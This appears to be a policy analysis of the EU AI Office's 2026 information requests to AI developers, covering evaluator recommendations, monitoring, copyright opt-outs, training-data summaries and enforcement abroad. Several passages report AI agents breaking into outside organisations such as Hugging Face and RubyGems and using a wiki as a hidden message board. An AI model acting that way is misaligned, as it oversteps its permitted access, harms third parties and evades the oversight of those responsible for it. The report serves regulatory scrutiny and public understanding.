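Accounts of this question differ slightly. Euractiv refers to safety recommendations from outside the company, which could include those from governments, academics or security researchers. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), an English retelling of the same interview, refers to recommendations from the evaluators who tested the model. Outsiders cannot tell which is right without the letters, but a company would be wise to answer the broader version.

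No provision obliges a developer to follow outsiders' recommendations. The legal basis is the general duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, which is hard to meet while ignoring credible warnings. The Code requires documentation that makes this easier to check. A signatory's report on a model must include the available reports from outside evaluators or explain why there were none, and its risk-management framework must describe whether and how outside input influences decisions to develop and release models.

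The most convincing answer would be a log showing, for each recommendation, who made it and when, who in the company decided on it, what changed, and whether a new test confirmed that the change worked. The log should include rejected recommendations too, because a rejection with good reasons is a better sign than a claim that the company accepted everything. Evaluators can be wrong, and a fix can make a model much less useful for a small gain in safety.

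An answer would be inadequate if the company said only that it welcomes feedback, has a team that reviews it, and takes safety seriously, without citing any cases. Dates can also show that the process was poor. If the evaluators' report arrived the day before the launch, their recommendations can't have affected the decision to release the model, whatever the company did afterwards.

Answers on this subject are probably the easiest of the four for the AI Office to check without testing a model, because the evaluators have their own records. Article 91 covers only providers, so the Office can't use it to compel evaluators to provide information, and confidentiality agreements may prevent some from volunteering it. But the Office could require the company to hand over the evaluator's original report and compare that with the company's description.

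### Monitoring after release

Testing before release can't cover everything that millions of users will try. Article 55 therefore covers risks that arise from a model's use, and companies need some way of finding out about serious incidents to meet their duty to track them. Signatories of the Code also commit to ongoing monitoring, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, and to revising their risk assessments when they learn something that undermines them.

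A good answer from a company that runs its own model would explain what the company records, how long it keeps the records, and what its automated filters look for. It would also state how many conversations the filters flagged in a month, how many of those a person read, how long that took, and how many accounts the company closed. These figures would show whether anyone acts on the alerts. For example, a company with four employees to review 50,000 alerts a month is doing little real monitoring.

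The usual weakness in monitoring is its coverage. A developer may monitor its own chatbot closely but see far less of what happens when businesses use the model through their own software or a cloud company's service. Some business customers pay for an arrangement under which the developer keeps no record of their prompts, and privacy law also limits how much a company can store. A company might have good reasons for each of these gaps, but an answer that described only the chatbot would hide them. An answer that offered only terms of use forbidding misuse and an email address for complaints would be even worse.

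Developers that publish their models' weights can't see how people use the copies. Those whose models carry systemic risk would have to describe other sources of information about use, such as user reports, public forums where people share modified versions, and outside researchers who study misuse.

Outside observers already collect some information of this kind. According to Borsa Italiana's report, the Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, counted more than 300 incidents of AI "out of control" in July 2026 and about 1,600 since the start of the year. The figures don't show how serious the incidents were, but the AI Office can compare them with companies' own records. If a developer reported no problems with a widely used model and outsiders had documented dozens, the developer would need to explain the difference.

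As Virkkunen described it, the monitoring question covers the use of models that are already public. The summer's break-ins happened during companies' own tests, so a company could answer fully and accurately without mentioning whether it watches its models during testing. The question about theft by AI is more relevant to those incidents, since it concerns what a model can reach from inside the company, but it covers stolen weights, not attacks on others. Unless the unpublished letters go further than her description, the AI Office would have needed other questions to find out how the incidents happened.

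## Late August 2026: the questions about copyright and training data

More than 30 companies had to explain to the Commission how they comply with EU copyright rules. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published a training-data summary or answered its informal questions about copyright. A company that had published a vague summary and answered the questions may therefore have been left out of this part of the inquiry, although vague summaries were at least as common as missing ones.

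The questions concern two of the duties in Article 53, the copyright policy and the training-data summary.

### How rights holders opt out of training

The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone, including companies, copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them. Rights holders can opt out by expressly reserving their rights, for example by machine-readable means for works on the public web. A provider's copyright policy must cover how it detects these reservations, including through state-of-the-art technology.

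The usual method is a robots.txt file, a short text file in a website's top-level directory with instructions for crawlers, the programs that collect web pages automatically. To keep Anthropic's training crawler off an entire site, the owner adds two lines, according to Anthropic:

```
User-agent: ClaudeBot
Disallow: /
```

The owner has to repeat this on every subdomain. Blocking the crawler's IP addresses instead may not work reliably, because the crawler then can't read the file.

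A crawler that respects reservations downloads a site's robots.txt before it collects anything else. It follows the rules that name it, or the general rules for all crawlers if no rules name it, and skips any page whose address those rules forbid.

A newspaper that wants to appear in search results but not in training data has to know the name of each developer's training crawler. Anthropic runs three crawlers, for training, for search, and for fetching pages at a user's request. On 30 October 2026, two months after the August letters, Anthropic began to honour a general "no AI training" signal, based on draft work at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. If a site's robots.txt file also has a rule for ClaudeBot, Anthropic's training crawler, that rule takes priority over the general signal.

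Robots.txt also gives control to the website's owner, who often isn't the author. A photographer can't edit the file of a magazine that bought her picture, so she would need to attach a reservation to the image itself, for example in its metadata. Companies that signed the copyright chapter of the Code of Practice commit to following robots.txt and other widely used machine-readable protocols, which can include metadata. They also commit to:

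- respecting paywalls and other technical barriers
- keeping their crawlers away from sites that courts or public authorities have recognised as persistent copyright infringers
- reducing the risk that their models reproduce protected works
- giving rights holders a contact point for complaints.

Reservations are harder to respect in datasets that somebody else collected. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers rely on, has its own crawler, so a site that blocked only OpenAI's GPTBot may still be in the archive. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the company applies GPTBot rules to such datasets where those rules are available. The equivalent section of Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026) covers only ClaudeBot, which respects robots.txt "where appropriate". The AI Office could usefully ask Anthropic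 when it considers respecting robots.txt inappropriate.

An opt-out may also come too late for pages a provider has already collected. Anthropic treats a block on ClaudeBot as a request to exclude the site's future material, which does not specify what happens to earlier material.

Major rights holders criticised the draft Code's rules on crawlers in March 2025. They said the draft "sets the bar so low as to provide no meaningful assistance" to authors and performers, Fortune (2025) reported. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief that Meta helped fund, defends the opt-out system because it doesn't require developers to get a licence for every work. It also calls for standard machine-readable rights reservations and clear criteria for when one is valid. Both sides would benefit from that, because crawlers need to recognise a reservation in order to follow it.

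### What the training-data summary must contain

Providers must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, published on 24 July 2025.

| Section | What the provider must disclose |
|---|---|
| 1. General information | The provider, model and release date; the types of data, their approximate size, the latest collection date and the languages |
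| 2.1 Public datasets | The name of each large dataset and a link to it; a general description of the others |
| 2.2 Private datasets | Whether it licensed data from rights holders, and of what type; the names of other private datasets only if they are already publicly known |
| 2.3 Crawled data | The crawlers, their purpose and behaviour, the collection period, the kinds of site, and a list of the main domain names |
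| 2.4 User data | Whether it trained on users' data, and from which products |
| 2.5 Synthetic data | Which AI models generated training data |
| 2.6 Other sources | A description of anything else, such as scanned books |
| 3. Data processing | How it respected reservations of rights and removed illegal content |

The summary covers every stage of training, from the first large run to later fine-tuning. It doesn't have to cover pages that a chatbot looks up while answering a question. The provider must publish the summary by the day the model goes on the EU market. If the provider trains the model further on new data that changes the summary, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

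Providers report the size of their training data in deliberately broad bands. For text, the bands are fewer than 1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. Kieran Maynard, who compiles published summaries into a dataset, found in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that the top band is no longer very informative, since SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, falls into the same band as Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

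A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type used in training. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens of public text, that means any dataset above 300 billion tokens.

The list of domain names is the most useful part for rights holders and the most disputed. The provider must list the top 10% of the domains it crawled, ranked by how much content it took from each. Smaller companies must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. If each crawled 400,000 domains, a large company would list 40,000 and a start-up 1,000.

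The MLex article *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about the requirement's scope. A company might, for instance, list only the few very large sites that together supplied 10% of its content. In its answers to companies' questions, the European Commission describes the list as the top 10% of all domains scraped, which favours a longer list.

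The list covers only websites that the provider or its contractors crawled. Common Crawl belongs in the section on public datasets, where the provider gives a name and a link but no domains, so a developer that relied entirely on Common Crawl would not have to list any websites.

### An adequate entry and a vague one

The table compares an invented entry for crawled data with the entry OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra on 2 September 2026, nine days after the August letters went out.

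| Field | Adequate entry (invented) | OpenAI's entry, in summary |
|---|---|---|
| Crawler | NordBot | GPTBot |
| Behaviour | Obeys robots.txt; doesn't enter paywalled pages or bypass captchas | Designed to respect robots.txt, and not designed to get round captchas or paywalls |
| Collection period | January 2025 to March 2026 | About March 2013 to May 2026 |
| Kinds of source | German and French news sites, recipe blogs, public forums and government portals | Reference, educational, scientific, technical, government and general-interest material |
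| Main domains | A downloadable file with 40,000 domain names, the top 10% of 400,000 | Types of site, such as patent repositories and document-sharing services, but no names |

With the invented entry, a newspaper publisher could search the file for its own domain. If the domain was listed, the publisher would know which crawler had visited and when, and could check its robots.txt rules for that period, but it wouldn't know which articles the company had used. If the domain wasn't listed, it might still be among the other 360,000. The Commission recommends that companies tell rights holders on request whether they used an unlisted domain, but this is voluntary.

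OpenAI's entry is clear about its crawler, but publishers cannot tell from it whether OpenAI used their sites. The dates also need explaining, because OpenAI was founded only in 2015. Elsewhere in the form, the Commission asks whether the company has licensed data from rights holders and offers "yes" or "no" as answers. OpenAI added a third box, "Other", and described broad partnerships that may include access to archives.

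Anthropic also listed types of websites for Claude Opus 5 instead of naming them. It said some had addresses ending in .com, .org and .net, but almost any web crawl would include such sites. It was more forthcoming about physical books and other texts, disclosing that it had acquired some for training.

### Who had published a summary

Four months after the duty to publish took effect, the think tank Open Future looked at what OpenAI, Google and Mistral had disclosed about models released since August 2025. Its *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) found only short passages in the companies' technical documents. OpenAI described GPT-5's training data in one sentence, which mentioned public internet data, data from partners, and material from users and human trainers.

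*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) was the first systematic study of these summaries. Two researchers at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin and one at Mozilla searched companies' websites, model pages and technical reports. By January 2026 they had found four summaries and a similar document from Microsoft, but none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

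The researchers scored each document on up to 242 points, giving 1 for sufficient information, 0.5 for partly sufficient and 0 for insufficient. They gave more weight to important points, such as details of data sources, and skipped questions that didn't apply. The points measured transparency (how clearly and completely the company had filled in the form) and usefulness (whether people could find, understand and act on the document).

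| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 93% | 97% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash (Poland) | 88% | 71% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87% | 95% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 83% | 86% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33% | 25% |

*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) argued that wealthy companies could surely manage what small teams had done. That is fair when it comes to publishing a summary at all, but the small teams had less to disclose. Bria trained only on licensed data, and the Commission asks very little about such data. Maynard found that the Apertus, Bielik and SmolLM3 teams reported no crawling of their own.

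Many companies published their training-data summaries just before enforcement began. OpenAI dated its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) 29 July, although the model had been on sale for months. Shortly before 2 August, Maynard counted summaries for 11 models from seven providers. He listed Anthropic as missing, though Anthropic had dated its Opus 5 summary 23 July. He may not have found it. No official register exists, and the AI Accountability Lab came across the pages of Google, Anthropic and Mistral almost by accident.

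By 7 August the lab had found 39 summaries and graded 38 of them. Most received a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. The lab found that:

- no provider had named the specific websites it crawled
- most providers mentioned Common Crawl without saying which edition they had used, so rights holders couldn't look up what it contained
- some, including Mistral, had not named their crawlers, so website owners couldn't block them by name
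- MiniMax was the only Chinese company with a summary.

In *GPAI Training Transparency*, the AI Accountability Lab later counted 80 summaries, including some from DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent. The August letters may have prompted some of these, but companies had also released new models and the lab had searched for longer. The lab also lists 46 models that it thinks should have a summary but don't. One is GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI may not need a separate summary for Sol if Sol shares a base model with GPT-5.6 Luna, which has one.

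Grades for the best-known models remain low. GPT-6 Astra has a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, Claude Opus 5 has a C and a D+, and Gemini 3 Pro has a C+ and a C. The lab's methodology, *Development of a Quality Assessment Framework*, defines D+ as "inadequate".

A low grade doesn't prove that a company broke the law, because the researchers chose the weights themselves and counted optional fields as mandatory to reward companies that disclose more. The missing domain names are much stronger evidence, because the Commission explicitly requires companies to list them.

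### Why companies disclosed so little

Blankvoort and colleagues note that Google and OpenAI told Euractiv in January that they were still working out what the rules required. That answer was reasonable because the form was new and its scope was disputed, but it was less reasonable for OpenAI in September, after a year of informal supervision.

Some of the gaps exist because older models have until August 2027 to comply. In January the Commission was still assessing whether some newer models had to comply immediately, according to Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data*. Open Future suspected that companies were also waiting for a competitor to publish the first complete summary.

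The industry objects to fuller disclosure mainly because it would reveal trade secrets. Reuters' *EU's new AI rules ignite battle over data transparency* (2024) called training data one of the industry's most closely guarded secrets. Developers compete partly on how they select and mix their data, and a rival that knew the details could copy them. The Commission accepted much of this argument, so the form doesn't require the proportions of each source, the names of licensing partners or a list of individual works.

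Rights holders and transparency campaigners think the Commission conceded too much. Open Future had proposed exact figures for the size and composition of datasets, and its paper *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticizes the Commission for settling for broad ranges. The paper also questions whether a properly completed form would reveal real secrets, because the large developers all draw on nearly the same public web. If so, their domain lists would look almost identical.

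The trade-secret argument is strong for the mix of data and the filters a company applies, but weak for the names of public websites, whose owners can often see a crawler's visits in their own records. Competitors might still learn something about a developer's priorities from a ranked list, but the Commission considered that concern when it settled on the top 10%.

Fear of lawsuits may matter as much as competition. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, and a domain list that included Reddit would help Reddit's case. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* warns that these public disclosures may expose providers to legal claims. But according to the AI Act's preamble, one purpose of the summary is to help copyright holders enforce their rights, so fear of lawsuits can hardly justify leaving out the names.

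Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that accountability requires knowing the practices and reasoning behind a dataset as well as its sources. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), a response to a Commission consultation on copyright, proposes a collective payment system because individual licences can't cover most of the works companies train on.

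### What the AI Office can decide

The AI Office can check whether a provider has a copyright policy and has filled in its training-data summary correctly. It can also act on complaints about a summary, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*.

The AI Office will not check whether a company used a particular book or article, or decide whether that use was lawful. Rights holders must take such disputes to national courts and prove that the company used their work and infringed their rights.

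The question of whether a policy works in practice falls between these. If a company promises in its policy to obey robots.txt but its crawler has ignored the file on thousands of sites, the Office could probably demand the crawler's settings and records and conclude that the company had no real policy. That finding would concern the company's system, and a publisher seeking compensation would still have to sue.

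A case before the Court of Justice of the European Union illustrates how hard it is to prove that a company used a particular work. The Hungarian press publisher Like Company sued Google over the Gemini chatbot's use of its articles. Advocate General Szpunar advised the Court on 3 November (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026) that the questions about training were hypothetical, because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on those articles. A domain list that included the publisher's address might have supplied some of the missing evidence.

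Szpunar considered the training questions anyway. In his view, training a language model involves copying protected works, but his reasoning favours applying the text and data mining exception. The opinion doesn't bind the Court. If the Court follows it, developers could train on works they can lawfully access unless the rights holder has opted out, so it would matter even more whether their crawlers detect opt-outs.

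He also examined whether EU copyright law can protect works against training outside the EU, where much of it takes place. The AI Act's preamble says that a provider selling a model in the EU should have a copyright policy wherever the training took place. The AI Office may therefore be able to question an American or Chinese company about how it respected rights reservations, even where a European court couldn't hear an infringement claim.

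## Which companies received the requests

The Commission has confirmed only that it wrote to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. It has not published a list, and no company appears to have said publicly that it received a request. In a LinkedIn post reported by The Star, Virkkunen added only that the companies are located across the world.

Far fewer than 30 companies train the most advanced models, so most of the recipients are probably smaller developers. The copyright letters went to developers that had not published a training-data summary or had ignored informal questions. A small company with no lawyers in Brussels could easily have done either.

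The Commission has been more open under the Digital Services Act, where it usually names the platforms it questions. Christoph argues that other platforms that might have treated the law as a formality changed course once they saw the Commission requesting information and publishing preliminary findings. Letters to unnamed companies have less influence on other developers, who don't know who received one or what was missing. But a start-up named before anyone had read its answer could lose customers just because it hadn't filled in a form.

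### Were Chinese companies among them?

Some accounts say that Chinese companies received letters, but nobody at the Commission seems to have said so on the record. The closest source is the spokesman in Borak's report of 26 August, who mentioned Asia but is not reported to have named a country or a company. The mention of Asia did not necessarily mean China, since Japan and South Korea also have developers of large models.

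An earlier article may have added to the confusion. On 31 July McNeil gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example of the companies the enlarged AI Office would monitor. The letters went out more than three weeks later, so the article is not evidence that DeepSeek received one.

At least one Chinese company probably received a request. On 7 August the AI Accountability Lab could find a training-data summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. Any other Chinese developer with a model already covered by the rules would have fitted Virkkunen's description of the companies she was writing to. No Chinese company was among the first signatories of the Code of Practice, and the Commission had said that companies outside the Code could expect more requests.

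### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

Several websites list OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as recipients, but the Commission has not confirmed any of them. The Commission acknowledged recent contacts with OpenAI and Anthropic about the cybersecurity risks of their models, according to *More than 30 AI companies were covered*, but did not say whether either had received a formal request.

Officials' statements suggest that at least some of the best-known companies did not receive requests. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the request did not go to every provider, because the Commission had been in very close dialogue with some of them in recent months. Agence Europe, a news agency that covers the EU institutions, reported that the letters went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office. Cornelißen (2026) relays that report in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* and notes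 that the Commission said it was in contact with both OpenAI and Anthropic.

But Virkkunen also confirmed that some developers of the "most advanced" models had received requests, and Mätzler reports extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. These statements are compatible, because that group is larger than three companies. Meta, xAI and some Chinese developers could belong to it.

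The public evidence supports only rough guesses about individual companies.

| Company | Reasons to expect a letter | Reasons to doubt it | August letter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its agents attacked Hugging Face | Signed the Code; in close contact with the Commission; published a training-data summary in July | Probably not |
| Anthropic | Its models broke into three organisations | Signed the Code; in close contact with the Commission; published a summary in July | Probably not |
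| Google | Its models are among the most advanced | Signed the Code; had published a summary | Unclear |
| Meta | Refused to sign the Code; its model broke into a company | No known reason | Probably |
| Mistral | Its summary did not name its crawlers | Signed the Code; had published a summary | Unclear |

The best evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic is a Euronews report, relayed by Bot Mutiny, that the AI Office had sent both companies formal requests about the break-ins by mid-October, after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. So until then, the Office had been relying on voluntary disclosures about the break-ins, though either company could still have received an August request about something else.

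None of the five companies in the table replied immediately when Euractiv asked on 26 August whether the Commission had contacted them, and none appears to have answered publicly since. Their silence is little evidence of whether they received requests, because admitting to a letter would make a company look as if it had neglected its duties, while denying it would raise questions about what the company had told the Commission privately.

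If these guesses are right, two of the three companies whose models did the hacking this summer may not have received a letter. Much of the news coverage would then have been misleading, because it presented the letters as a response to those incidents.

### Fewer formal demands for cooperative companies

A company that talks to the AI Office may therefore avoid a formal request, at least for a while. The Commission had more or less announced this when it promised to trust signatories of the Code more. Before enforcement began, an official told Tech Policy Press that the Office wanted to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with providers.

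There is a good practical case for this. The two enforcement units have 71 people, and someone has to read the answer to every letter. Formally requesting documents the Office already holds would waste time on both sides. The approach also gives companies a reason to volunteer information early, sometimes before a model is on the market. If a company expected the same formal letter whatever it did, its lawyers might well advise it to say nothing until the letter came.

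The main problem is that information from a dialogue is less dependable. The Commission can fine a company for a misleading answer to a formal request, but Article 101 doesn't mention statements made in informal meetings. The Office would then have the weakest guarantees of accuracy from the companies with the most capable models. For example, OpenAI's first public account of the Hugging Face attack left out the agents' message board. The omission may have been honest, since the company was still investigating, but a regulator that relies on voluntary accounts will sometimes have to work from similarly incomplete ones.

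A company can cooperate with the Commission and still be unsafe. OpenAI and Anthropic were talking to the Commission throughout the summer, and their agents broke into other organisations anyway. Outsiders can't check the selection because the Commission doesn't say which companies it spared or why, so a rival might suspect that regular meetings in Brussels count for more than good documentation. The researchers and civil-society groups who urged the Commission to use its new powers "with confidence" presumably wanted a firmer approach.

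The October letters, sent about seven weeks after the first round, partly answer this criticism because they show that a dialogue does not protect a company for good. The selection makes sense for copyright, since anyone can see whether a company has published a summary, but it is harder to defend for safety, where most of the relevant facts are inside the company. The Office could have sent the cooperative companies a short formal request to confirm in writing what they had already told it and to correct anything out of date. Replying would have taken little effort and made the companies liable for their answers.

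### When the Act applies to a company outside the EU

Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, so the requests depend on the Commission's authority over companies abroad. Article 2 of the AI Act applies the rules to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is established. Placing a model on the market means supplying it there for the first time, for distribution or use, in the course of a commercial activity, even for free.

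The Commission reads this broadly. Its guidelines give examples such as:

- offering the model through an API
- uploading it to a public repository for download
- building it into a chatbot or a phone app that people in the EU can use.

A developer in Shanghai that puts a model's weights on Hugging Face has probably placed the model on the EU market, even if it has never had a European customer.

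The Act's rules for AI systems reach further than the duties in Chapter V, which depend on whether the model itself is on the EU market. According to HSF Kramer, the Act covers operators outside the EU if people in the EU use the system's output. This could include a Chinese company that used its own system to write reports for a client in Milan.

A developer can avoid those duties by keeping its model out of the EU. In the Commission's view, the developer must clearly and unequivocally exclude distribution and use there. If a European company builds the model into a product anyway, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider. Some developers exclude the EU in their licences. Tencent's licences for several Hunyuan models, for example, state that they do not apply in the EU.

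Outsiders can't always tell which models are on the EU market. When journalists asked in September which versions of the American companies' models were available in the EU, the Commission declined to answer, according to Cornelißen.

### Authorised representatives

Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative. The representative must check that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and met its other duties, keep a copy of the documentation for ten years, and give the AI Office the information it needs on a reasoned request. If the representative has reason to believe that the provider is breaking the rules, it must end the mandate and tell the Office why.

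A representative that resigns has to explain itself to the Office, which could be quite useful because a company's ordinary lawyers would never do so. However, Article 101 provides for fines on providers and does not mention representatives, so a representative with a difficult client faces more risk to its reputation than to its finances.

Large American developers can appoint a European subsidiary as their representative, and smaller companies can hire a firm such as Mätzler's Prighter, so some of the August letters probably went to or through firms like his. A company that needed a representative and had none would already be in breach of Article 54 when the request arrived.

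Many Chinese developers may not need an authorised representative in the EU. They often publish their weights under permissive licences, and an open model without systemic risk is exempt from this requirement and from most of the documentation. This leaves the AI Office without an EU contact for some of the companies it would find hardest to reach. A developer that also offers a paid API probably keeps the exemption if the same model remains free to download. It would lose the exemption if its licence excluded Europeans, because anyone must be allowed to use the model. However, a developer that had kept its model off the EU market wouldn't need the exemption.

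As Chinese open models approach the best American ones, more of them will carry systemic risk, and their developers will lose the exemption.

### A company with no assets in the EU

Suppose a developer in Chengdu has a turnover of €30 million and no office, staff or bank account in the EU. In March 2026 it published an open model on Hugging Face under a permissive licence. The model uses 40 billion parameters for each token, and the company trained it on 20 trillion tokens. A common estimate of training computation is six times the product of these two figures, or 4.8 × 10^24 operations. That is well above the 10^23 guideline for general-purpose models and about half the threshold for systemic risk.

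The company therefore doesn't need a representative or technical documentation for the authorities, but it still needs a copyright policy and a training-data summary, which it doesn't have. The AI Office writes to its headquarters in Chengdu to ask for both and gets no reply.

The Office would probably write again and explain the consequences of not replying. If the company still didn't reply, the Commission could open proceedings and eventually impose a fine of up to €15 million, which is half the company's annual turnover. A proportionate fine would be much smaller.

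The Commission would have difficulty collecting the money. The EU treaties let it enforce fines through member states' courts, but this company owns nothing in those countries. A Chinese court would be very unlikely to collect a penalty for a foreign regulator. If European businesses paid for the company's API, a court in the EU might be able to seize what they owed it, which could be a few thousand euros.

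A company with a base in the EU, by contrast, gives the Commission premises to inspect and a business from which to collect a fine. In December 2025, the Commission carried out an unannounced inspection in Ireland of Temu, an online marketplace with a Chinese parent company, in a case under the EU's rules on foreign subsidies. The law firm Sorainen (2026) reports the Commission's preliminary view that Temu failed to comply with several requests for information, which suggests that a European office doesn't guarantee good answers.

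The Commission could also order the Chengdu company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that sells access would lose its European customers under such an order, but the effect on an open model would be much smaller. The company could ignore the order, and even if it deleted the files from Hugging Face, thousands of people might already have copies.

Articles 91 to 93 give the Commission powers over providers, not over the websites that host their models, but the Digital Services Act requires hosting services to deal with illegal content once somebody notifies them of it. German regulators took this route in 2025 when they reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google, which distribute it. They objected that Chinese law gave the app's users no enforceable rights. Asia Business Outlook's *EU Targets App Stores Over China's DeepSeek AI Model* links this strategy to the difficulty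 of enforcing European law directly against Chinese companies. The Commission could try something similar with a model repository, but it would have to argue that a model counts as illegal content because its developer never published a summary, a question no court has decided.

The Chengdu company might answer anyway for commercial reasons. European businesses that build on its model have their own customers and regulators to satisfy, and some would switch to a competitor with better documentation. If the company later opened a European office, the Commission could try to collect the unpaid fine there. A developer that only wanted people to download its model would have much less reason to reply.

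Collecting a fine from an American company such as OpenAI or Google would be fairly easy, because these companies have European subsidiaries and substantial European revenue. But fining them would carry a political risk. McNeil noted that recent EU antitrust fines on American technology companies have already annoyed President Trump.

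## September to November 2026: further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic may not have received formal letters in August, but by mid-October the AI Office had sent both companies formal requests about their agents' break-ins. Two more incidents involving OpenAI's agents had become public in the preceding weeks.

### The Austrian wiki

On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used the DseWiki, a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later the Commission confirmed to Reuters that OpenAI had filed an incident report about it, according to Cornelißen.

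Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier would not say when the report had arrived. OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known about the wiki for weeks before 5 September. Under the Code of Practice, the company would have had five days to report the incident if it was a serious cybersecurity breach, or 15 if it was serious harm to property. A report filed in August, soon after the leadership found out, may well have been on time, but one filed only when the story became public was probably late.

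It's also possible that neither deadline applied. If the wiki lets visitors edit its pages, agents could leave messages there without breaking into anything. The damage may also have been small. A cautious company would report a doubtful case anyway, because reporting a minor incident does it little harm and failing to report a serious one can lead to a fine.

Regnier said that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and that companies have to be precise about the measures they plan to take. He did not say whether OpenAI's report was precise enough.

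### ENISA starts testing

By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The companies had agreed to this voluntarily.

ENISA cannot compel a company to give it access, so its tests depend on the terms it agreed with each one. The tests are not model evaluations under Article 92.

Its work could still help the AI Office, but testing a finished model would reveal little about how the summer's break-ins happened. The break-ins depended on how the companies had set up their test environments and whether anyone was watching, which the Office can learn only from the companies' records and staff.

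### RubyGems and the talk of recalls

On 11 September, researchers disclosed that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a registry of ready-made code for the Ruby programming language. The attack took place in May, two months before the one on Hugging Face. METR's investigation focused on one week in July, so it would not have covered the May attack.

Attacks on code registries worry security experts because malicious code planted in a popular package may run in every project that installs it. The timing is also awkward for OpenAI, because the public learned of the attack from outside researchers about four months after it happened. It is unclear whether OpenAI had told the Commission by then.

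At the Commission's press briefing the same day, a journalist asked about the incidents with OpenAI's agents. Regnier replied, "It is high time for these providers to get their house in order." He said the Commission could evaluate models and require companies to reduce risks, and that "in extreme cases" it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". According to Cornelißen, this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised the possibility of a recall in connection with specific incidents.

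Cornelißen's headline calls this a threat, which is a little strong. Regnier listed the powers that Article 93 already gives the Commission and did not announce a plan to use any of them.

The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. Withdrawing a system stops further supply, while recalling it also means taking back or disabling the copies that customers already have. The difference mostly disappears for a model that runs on its developer's own servers, because either order would mean switching it off for European users.

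A recall would also be a poor response to the attack on Hugging Face. The Commission can't recall the research model that did most of the damage, because it was never on the market. Withdrawing GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a small part, from the European market would cost OpenAI money without making its internal tests safer. An order to reduce risks would be more useful, although the Commission would have to evaluate a model first.

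Cornelißen also considers a recall unlikely, but he advises businesses that build on a particular model to treat its availability in the EU as a separate risk and to try out a second provider before they need one. The American restrictions in June had already shown how quickly a government order could remove a model.

### Formal requests to both companies

In an interview with a network of European news agencies, technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The German agency dpa reported this on 9 October, the date of Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026), a longer version, reports that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests. This appears to be the first time a member of the Commission said so on the record.

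Some leading figures in the AI industry had warned that AI might one day wipe out humanity, and Virkkunen said such statements could be marketing. But she added that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. She saw a clear danger that companies under competitive pressure would release products they had not tested enough. She thought the risks were mainly in cybersecurity for now, but that more serious ones, such as biological weapons and use by terrorists, were possible later.

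Also on 9 October, she opened a special Scientific Panel meeting on models escaping control. In her speech she mentioned incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent organisations that evaluate models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. In early August, only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had publicly disclosed break-ins.

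Five days later, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported the reason for the formal requests. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which describes the article, both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about the break-ins, but the Office had judged the documents insufficient. The panel's experts also worried that many incidents might go unreported, and that leading developers were investing in ever more powerful models without adequate security.

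### Were these new requests?

Some of the October coverage suggests that Virkkunen was only naming two of the companies that had received letters in August. Inside IT, for example, notes that the Commission had earlier confirmed more than 30 requests without naming any company, and presents her statement as supplying names. Her mention of Chinese companies is consistent with this reading, since no Chinese developer was known to have had a break-in like OpenAI's.

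Her own descriptions add to the confusion. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, she described the requests much as she had to Euractiv in August. She spoke to the panel of the "first" requests, which had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

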